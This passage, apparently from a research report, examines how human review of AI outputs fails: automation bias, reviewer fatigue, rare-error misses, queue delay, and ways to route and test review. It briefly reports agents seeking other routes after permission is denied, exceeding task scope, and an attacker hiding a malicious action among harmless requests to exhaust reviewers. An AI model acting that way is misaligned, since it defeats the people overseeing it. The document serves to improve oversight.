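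The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 percent may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the higher figure and nobody in the experiment read the images without a suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment gives no estimate of how often they would follow it in routine screening.

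Experience protected residents much better in a later experiment. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the right next step 45.3 percent of the time when the estimate was misleading, compared with 77.3 percent when it was sound. For cancers, the figures were 48 and 92 percent. Advanced residents' overall accuracy barely changed, at 89.3 and 90.7 percent.

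The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so an advanced resident had a good chance of noticing that they did not fit the description. The residents did notice to some extent, as their median confidence on a five-point scale was 2 for the misleading estimates and 4 for the sound ones. Among early-stage residents, median confidence in the misleading estimates was still 3, and many of them followed the advice even though they only partly trusted it.

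Wrong advice may mislead people about equally whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's verdict could therefore be misled if that verdict is wrong.

### Physicians and a language model

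Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

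The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the second group did as well on those as the first group did, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. That is a far higher catch rate than in the mammography experiment. This may be partly because following the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

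Physicians in the trial did worse with flawed advice than they would have with sound advice. But they still did much better than the AI would have done alone, since it was wrong on three of the six cases and could have been right at most half the time. For an operator who couldn't replace such an AI, the physicians' review would have been well worth having.

### When doctors ignore the AI

Evidence from working hospitals looks more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), Tao, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two medical centres in western China to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If the 111 specialists had adopted its suggestions uncritically, their notes for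 the chatbot group should have differed from their notes for the other patients. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of notes did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter when patients had used the chatbot by themselves, at 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. On diagnosis, the reports matched the specialists' notes in about two thirds of cases and contradicted them in very few. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare with the report.

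However, nobody planted errors in the reports. If the chatbot was usually right, specialists who copied it and those who thought for themselves would have written much the same notes. A few missed errors in diagnosis would barely affect a comparison of hundreds of notes. The trial makes it unlikely that specialists copied the chatbot wholesale, but gives little evidence of how often they catch its errors.

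People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on six complex cases, comparing those who could use GPT-4 with those who had only conventional resources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not test why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answer.

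According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of the studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This distrust matters for a routing rule because it produces false corrections.

Too much trust and too little can occur in the same place, as *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, points out, and even in the same person. For this reason, the share of outputs that a reviewer accepts is a poor measure of performance. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and two invented reviewers each accept 80 percent of its outputs:

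| | Accepts right outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Accepts overall | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Farid | 95% | 20% | 80% | 92% |

The last column is based on the assumption that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output corrects it, and one who rejects a right output makes it wrong. Eva is equally likely to approve right and wrong outputs, and her reviews make the AI's output worse overall. An operator who saw only the approval rates could not tell her from Farid. A remedy for automation bias has to make reviewers better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as Farid is, and only making them more suspicious may not help.

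### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can go on. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

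Even people who commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation can still abandon it. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, led a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI. The researchers had shifted the AI's recommendation by one category in 30 percent of cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the shifted advice in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they dropped a correct judgment for the wrong recommendation in 33.9 percent. With 180 cases in each condition, the two figures are practically the same.

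Having the reviewer do the whole task and then compare answers is slow. For a legal memo or a large code change, it could take many times as long as reading the AI's output. Combining the two answers by a fixed rule would at least stop the reviewer from abandoning their own. People may also dislike being forced to think. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that measures that encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance but get worse ratings from users.

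In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 participants did writing tasks in which they reviewed a plan proposed by an AI. A design that drew attention to the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Participants found a different design, built on "what if" questions, more helpful. Reviewers' preferences may therefore be a bad way to choose between designs.

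### Showing how sure the AI is

Reviewers can read a confidence signal in seconds. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answer when it includes a first-person expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". This helps if such phrases appear mainly in wrong answers. If they appear everywhere, reviewers become more suspicious of good and bad answers alike, and if wrong answers are worded confidently, the errors are harder to catch.

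General warnings seem to do little to stop reviewers from accepting wrong outputs. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning doesn't help reviewers identify which outputs are wrong.

If an operator already uses the AI's uncertainty to choose what people review, showing reviewers its confidence scores will give them little new information, because nearly everything in the queue will have a low score.

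### Explanations and evidence

Explanations can persuade reviewers to accept an answer instead of exposing the bad reasoning behind it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions. People also took longer to decide, and their times varied more, but their decisions were no more accurate on average.

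Whether an explanation helps reviewers depends largely on how much effort it takes to check the answer. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A highlighted route through a maze meets that condition because anyone can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall. A paragraph about why a patient probably has lupus doesn't meet it, because checking the paragraph takes nearly as much medical reasoning as making the diagnosis.

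In the Milan study, radiologists followed wrong advice less often when the recommendation came with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. They followed it in 17.8 percent of cases when they saw the advice first and 17.2 percent when they saw it second, about half the earlier rates. A radiologist can glance at the coloured area and judge whether anything is there. But the study had only six readers, who all used the heatmaps in their last session, after two rounds with the same images. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original output, they could have revealed the alterations, but they would not reveal an AI's own mistakes in this way.

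When people review AI-generated text, sources seem to help them catch wrong answers better than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* summarises research in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped people reject the wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that answers with sources were associated with less overreliance and with users being more confident in their own answers.

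In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70 percent of which were correct, using either the full document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI explanation. They were faster with passages or explanations than with the full document, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But explanations made people worse at detecting the wrong answers. Retrieved passages therefore look like the better choice for review, since its purpose is to catch wrong answers.

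### Making the check cheaper

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a reviewer who skims a code change as weighing the effort of checking it against the benefit. Telling the reviewer to be more careful changes neither. The book argues that verifying an output must take less effort than accepting it uncritically. This is hard to achieve because clicking "approve" takes almost no effort, but a screen can come closer by showing the relevant test result or source next to each claim.

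A tool can help reviewers find errors faster without making them noticeably more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) ran three user studies on an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then built a screen that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the effect on their accuracy was negligible. Such a screen can still be worth having when reviewers' hours are limited, because they can use the time saved to review more outputs. The extra confidence is a worry if it leads people to stop looking sooner.

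Seeing all of the AI's work seems to help reviewers more than seeing part of it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people who saw a partial solution relied less on incorrect answers than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw the complete solution relied on them least. In another study it cites, users were better able to check and steer data analyses that were broken into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

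### Training reviewers

Training takes time only once, so a 20-hour course spread over 10,000 reviews adds about seven seconds to each. It would be well worth the time if it raised the catch rate even slightly, but there is little evidence on whether it does. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken such a course, and flawed advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group, which might have done worse.

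The content of training probably matters. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment began with ten correct AI suggestions in a row, which in effect trained them to trust the AI. The Milan researchers propose instead training reviewers on the ways AI commonly fails and on cases where people and the AI disagreed. Neither study compared the two approaches.

### What automation bias does to a review queue

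A fluent, confident error, such as an invented precedent in a well-written legal brief, can be both high-risk and hard for reviewers to catch. If the operator prioritizes low-confidence outputs for review, a person may never see the error. A better risk model may put it at the top of the queue, but a reviewer may then find it convincing and approve it. That review uses part of the review budget without preventing the harm, and it leaves a record that a person checked the output.

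Benefit ranking would move such outputs down the queue if its estimates come from reviewers who saw the AI's answer. That saves reviewers' time but leaves the harm in place. Changing what the reviewer sees would often be better. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 10 percent of the errors in output A, so reviewing it prevented 0.52 units of harm, while reviewing B instead prevented 1.24. If a new screen put the cited cases next to A's claims and raised the catch rate to 40 percent, reviewing A would prevent 2.32 units. The screen would therefore prevent an additional 1.80 units, two and a half times the 0.72 gained by switching to B.

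The extra review time also matters. A took 3 minutes to review before the change. If it takes 6 with the new screen, the effect per minute still more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.39. Having the reviewer research the question independently could achieve the same catch rate, but if each review took more than about 13 minutes, the effect per minute would be lower than at the start.

Remedies that make reviewers more suspicious suit some outputs better than others. Suppose a warning raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points and false corrections from 5 to 10 percent. The review effect rises from 0.52 to 1.04 for A and barely changes for B, from 1.24 to 1.28. For C, which is only 2 percent likely to be wrong, it falls from −0.096 to −0.272, because almost all the outputs the reviewer changes were already correct. An operator could therefore keep warnings and independent judgments for the outputs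 most likely to be wrong.

An operator that adds sources to the review screen, or removes a confident summary from it, has to measure catch rates and false corrections again. It can do this by randomly assigning reviewed outputs to the old screen or the new one, which doesn't require releasing any output unreviewed.

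## How workload and the mix of cases change reviewers' performance

Catch rates and false corrections also depend on what else a reviewer has checked. Someone who has just approved 200 harmless outputs may miss an error they would have caught at the start of the day. If an operator measures the effect of review under one routing rule and then adopts another, the switch changes reviewers' workload and mix of cases, so the measured effect may no longer hold.

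### When one review affects another

The methods for estimating review effects assume that reviewing one output does not change the outcome of another, which statisticians call "no interference between units". If this assumption fails, the outcome of output i depends on the whole list of review decisions, and its review effect becomes

E[Yᵢ(0, w₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(1, w₋ᵢ)],

where w₋ᵢ stands for the decisions about all the other outputs. The same output then has a different review effect in each queue it might join.

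Suppose 20 percent of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors when checking 50 outputs a day but only 25 percent when checking 200. The reviewer corrects 6 errors a day at the lower workload and 10 at the higher one, so the extra 150 reviews add only 4 corrections. An operator who assumed the catch rate would stay at 60 percent would expect 24 corrections a day at the higher workload.

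Waiting can have a similar effect. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) studies experiments in which a limited number of staff, such as nurses or teachers, help participants on demand. It shows that adding participants without adding staff shrinks the measured effect, because people have to wait for help. A pilot with a short review queue may likewise overstate what the same reviewers would achieve with a long one.

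*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers more direct evidence that one case affects the next. Its participants worked with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect they had to notice themselves. Right after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

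### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

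Testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated classifier, which judges each command in place of the user, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed give this breakdown:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89 to about 90 percent.

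Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because those who approved requests fastest may also have been the ones who reached 50.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results while making the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be with a company's database. The study also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary commands and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company called the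 classifier arguably a step back for anyone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Some users stop reviewing altogether, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to the incident in 80 of 290 reports.

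People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

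Unwanted actions made up 39 percent of those 18 requests, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. This may explain part of the difference, but Yan also described every action in plain language, ran a short session, and included some unwanted actions as mild as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

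Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They may become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they may demand more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's cutoff for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets apart did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in the cutoff may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts.

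We can work out what such a shift would mean for two review queues. Assume that harmful outputs look 2.5 standard deviations more suspicious than good ones on average, with a bell curve for each. Assume also that the reviewer misses 30 percent of harmful outputs when they are 1 percent of the queue, as in the early experiment, and 10 percent when they are 30 percent of it. For 1,000 reviews, this gives:

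| Share harmful | Harmful outputs | Caught | Missed | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| 30% | 300 | 270 | 30 | 78 |

A higher cutoff is sometimes the right choice. If the reviewer applied the stricter standard of the second queue to the first, they would catch 9 harmful outputs instead of 7, but would stop about 110 good outputs instead of 24. The 2 additional catches would come with 86 more false corrections, which is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than 43 times as bad as a false correction. Reviewers may therefore be right to relax when they are looking for minor factual slips and slips are rare, but not when they are looking for a command that would delete a company's data.

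Risk ranking puts more harmful outputs in the queue, which may raise the share of them that reviewers catch. Estimates for single outputs don't account for this advantage. If an operator measures a 90 percent catch rate in that queue and then switches to a benefit ranking that selects less risky outputs, reviewers may catch a smaller share than the estimates predict.

Asking several people to judge each output may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups showed the same pattern as individuals. Combining more judgments usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in one condition where 10 percent of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. Majority voting does not help in that case because if three people each independently miss 55 percent of targets, their majority vote misses about 57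 percent.

These findings may not carry over fully to reading AI-written text, and they depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right, because when targets are rare, most feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can shift the opposite way and begin to count milder examples as clear ones become rare. For example, a moderator who sees fewer threats might start treating rude messages as threats. Reviewers of AI outputs often learn little about outcomes, so an operator should measure both misses and false corrections instead of assuming which way these will change.

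### Queues of hard or flagged cases

A routing rule that removes the easy outputs makes harmful ones less rare among those reviewed, but it may also tire reviewers faster. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. Fatigue can therefore lead reviewers to make false corrections as well as miss errors, and an operator that tracks only missed errors would not notice the false corrections.

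The label "flagged" also affects what reviewers expect. In experiments, people who were led to believe they were missing targets reported targets more often, even though the share of targets had not changed. If a third of flagged outputs have been harmful, reviewers will probably be suspicious of the next one. They may relax when an output is labeled as part of a random sample. Comparing catch rates for the two groups of outputs would then partly measure the effect of the labels. Hiding the reason an output is in the queue would reduce this problem.

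Yan's study suggests that raising the share of bad cases is not enough to make reviewers catch more of them. In one condition, a model approved 8 required actions by itself and left the participant to decide on the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones. This raised the share of unwanted actions among the requests from 39 to 70 percent, yet participants blocked 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than participants who decided on all 18 actions. They may have trusted the model's screening, or the session may have been too short for rarity and fatigue to matter.

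### Models of reviewers who tire or change

The basic deferral rule compares the AI's chance of being right with a fixed estimate of the person's. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead let the person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have handled. It rises during a short warm-up, then falls along the curve

accuracy after n cases = b + (a − b) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

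where a is peak accuracy, b is the lowest level it approaches, m is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply it falls. With one of their example curves and a session of 100 cases, a is 95 percent, b is 50 percent, m is 50 and k is 0.09. Accuracy is then about 92 percent after 20 cases, 73 percent after 50 and 53 percent after 80. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time on the remaining cases, it should take over after about 42.

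Each case a person handles makes them slightly worse on later ones, so comparing the current accuracy of the person and the AI isn't enough to decide who should take a case. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a system to maximize accuracy over a whole session, with limits on the share of cases that people handle. It can leave a case with the AI now to keep the person fresh for a harder one later. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every split of work between people and AI that they tested.

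The tests used only simulated people, whose accuracy followed the same type of curve that the system had trained on. In the model, every case is equally tiring and nobody recovers until the next session.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simpler curve to show how extra review could make an AI agent less safe. Turan assumes that reviewers are perfect up to a set number of reviews, then lose 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 proposed actions, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when reviewers saw everything, compared with 42 percent when they saw only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. An attacker could exploit this weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless requests.

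Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and any curve this steep makes reviewing everything worse than reviewing only a part. Turan also assumed that fresh reviewers are perfect, but Anthropic's testers stopped only 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Mou and colleagues' system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular curve, and also uses whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on classifying small pictures, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It raised overall accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance.

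Most of this gain came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit by adding the time of day and the number of reviews so far to its model of the review effect. Feedback matters more on an unusual day, but the system gets it only for cases it sends to the expert. If it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it can't detect when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending one anyway.

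### When waiting does harm

A long queue can do damage even if reviewers never tire. Imagine a reviewer who can check 10 outputs an hour on average, with random arrivals and review times. Standard queueing formulas give:

| Outputs sent per hour | Average time until review ends | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |

Sending reviewers 1.5 more outputs an hour means that 15 more are waiting or under review at any moment. Each additional output therefore causes 10 hours of delay in total, most of it for other outputs. Reviewing an additional output is worthwhile only if the review prevents more harm than those 10 hours of delay cause.

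Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for this drawback in a rule for routing social media posts to human reviewers. An AI first decides whether to keep or remove each post, and that decision stands until a person reviews the post. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, and a wrongly removed post loses its value to readers.

For posts of a given type, let r be the expected loss per hour from the AI's better choice, let ℓ be how many hours such a post normally attracts readers, and let β be a weight the platform chooses. The rule sends a post to review when

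β · r · ℓ > number of posts of that type already waiting.

Suppose half the posts of one type each do 6 units of harm an hour and the other half each bring 4 units of benefit. Keeping them all loses an average of 3 units per post an hour, and removing them all loses 2, so r is 2. Over 24 hours, removal loses 48 units per post that a correct review could save. If every post of another type does 0.1 units of harm an hour, the AI can remove them all, so r is 0 and review adds nothing. A threshold based on average harm would rank the second type as more borderline and might send it to people first.

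Lykouris and Weng's rule also becomes more selective as the queue grows, whereas a fixed threshold sends too many posts to reviewers when arrivals surge and too few when reviewers are free. They proved that the rule's average loss, compared with a benchmark that respects the reviewers' limits, grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. Leaving every post to the AI, or every post to people, makes this loss grow at least in proportion to that time.

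In the model, human reviewers are always right, so it covers delay but not fatigue. Delay does a different kind of harm when an operator holds outputs until someone has checked them, because harmful outputs do no damage while they wait but good ones arrive late, as when a patient needs a prescription renewed.

### Session limits

The radiology study on which Mou and colleagues based one of their simulations gives some support for breaks. Trainee radiologists' performance fell during each working day, partly recovered after a midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

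Shorter sessions can at best restore a fresh reviewer's performance. If a break raised the catch rate of Anthropic's testers from 5 percent back to 17 percent, they would still approve 83 percent of dangerous commands. Asking people less often may not help either. In another of Yan's conditions, participants first set their own rules for what the agent could do, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. They then approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is rough because their rules affected which requests they saw, but it provides no evidence that fewer requests made them more careful.

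### Planted test cases

Airport security systems in many countries insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they found the weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted cases help people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the images. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary images raised the share of real targets they found, without increasing false alarms.

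When students had to find both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were one letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Planting wrong numbers in AI-written reports might therefore not help reviewers notice invented citations. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, rather than by providing feedback.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one, a burst of images with many targets and feedback, raised detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

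Planted cases take review time. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, they were a sixth of all the images. But they let the operator measure the catch rate directly, which ordinary review records rarely do. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of error is about 60 percent, give or take 14 points. The operator must ensure that a planted error can never take effect, as Anthropic did in its study by changing only the text that testers saw.

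### Mixed queues

Mixing different kinds of output gives reviewers some variety and changes how common harmful outputs seem. If an operator combines 100 flagged outputs, 30 of them harmful, with 100 randomly sampled outputs, 2 of them harmful, then 16 percent of the combined queue is harmful. Reviewers may become more alert to errors in the random sample and less alert to those in the flagged outputs.

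That tradeoff could be worthwhile when the random sample is meant to find problems the routing rule misses. If the flagged outputs matter most, separate sessions may work better, though reviewers would then know whether they were checking flagged or random outputs. The studies above tested planted targets and bursts of them, not mixtures of real AI outputs, so an operator should compare catch rates in mixed and separate sessions.

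### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents and 3 percent of its requests to run a command. They seem to engage more with plans, but the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

A plan can also contain information that no single step does. An agent may be allowed to open a customer list and to send email, but doing one after the other could leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving actions one by one is already showing strain, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

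One plan might replace 50 command approvals. If each approval takes 12 seconds, a reviewer could spend 10 minutes on the plan without using more time overall. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission, and that they can exceed the scope of a task without crossing any permission boundary. An operator that relies on plan review therefore also needs a way to detect when the agent departs from the plan and to send the changed plan back to the reviewer.

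## Testing whether a routing rule prevents more harm

An operator that builds a benefit ranking still has to find out whether it prevents more harm than the risk ranking it would replace. The obvious score is the number of harmful outputs that each rule puts in front of reviewers, but it can favour the wrong rule. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, 400 of which would do harm without review, and reviewers have time for 2,000. With invented numbers, the two rules might compare like this:

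| | Risk ranking | Benefit ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs in the queue | 240 (12%) | 140 (7%) |
| Harmful outputs that reviewers put right | 150 | 130 |
| Good outputs that reviewers spoil | 90 | 10 |
| Harmful outputs left in the queue after review | 180 (9%) | 20 (1%) |
| Harms averted | 60 | 120 |
| Harmful outputs among all 10,000 | 340 | 280 |

The risk queue contains 100 more harmful outputs, and reviewers correct 20 more of them. But reviewing it prevents only half as much harm, because reviewers spoil far more good outputs. A manager who counted harmful outputs caught or corrected would therefore pick the wrong rule. The harm rate among reviewed outputs can also mislead, since it would be low for a queue that was nearly all harmless before review. The right comparison is between the total harm from all 10,000 outputs under each rule, including those nobody reviewed.

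The benefits that a ranking predicts also can't show whether it works, because errors in the AI's probabilities can distort them. In one set of simulations in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, shifting the AI's log-odds by 1, which turns a 50 percent probability into 73 percent, caused the paper's method to assign value to human input in about half of the cases where it had none.

The most direct test is to run both rules. The operator could randomly choose which rule applies each day, then compare harm rates across all outputs. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing a harm rate of 3.4 percent from one of 2.8 percent takes about 13,100 outputs under each rule, and more if outputs from the same day resemble each other. This test includes the effects of workload and case mix, which change with the rule. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies,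 warns that people's success rate may depend on the routing rule, because a more selective rule may send them harder cases.

### Reading an uplift curve

A direct test compares only the rules that the operator runs. But the operator can use data from randomized review to score any number of rules, as researchers scored rankings in the trials described earlier.

Suppose reviewers spend a month on 2,000 outputs chosen at random from the 10,000. Of the 2,000 outputs at the top of the benefit ranking, about 400 will have been reviewed and 1,600 will not. If 4 of the 400 and 112 of the 1,600 caused harm, the rates are 1 and 7 percent, so reviewing all 2,000 would have prevented about 120 harms (95 percent interval 88 to 152). The same calculation for the risk ranking gives 60 (95 percent interval −4 to 124). One month of data is therefore too little to tell which rule prevents more harm. If the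 two rules select almost entirely different outputs, about three months of data would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Averaging the doubly robust scores of the outputs a rule selects gives the same kind of estimate, usually with less noise, because the scores remove differences in harm that a model can predict.

Repeating the calculation for larger and larger queues gives an uplift curve, also known as a Qini curve. It plots the harm prevented against the number of reviews, with outputs taken in the order of the ranking. For the invented system, the curves might pass through these points:

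| Outputs reviewed | Harms averted, random order | Risk ranking | Benefit ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 | 60 | 120 |
| 4,000 | 64 | 115 | 170 |
| 6,000 | 96 | 150 | 190 |
| 8,000 | 128 | 165 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

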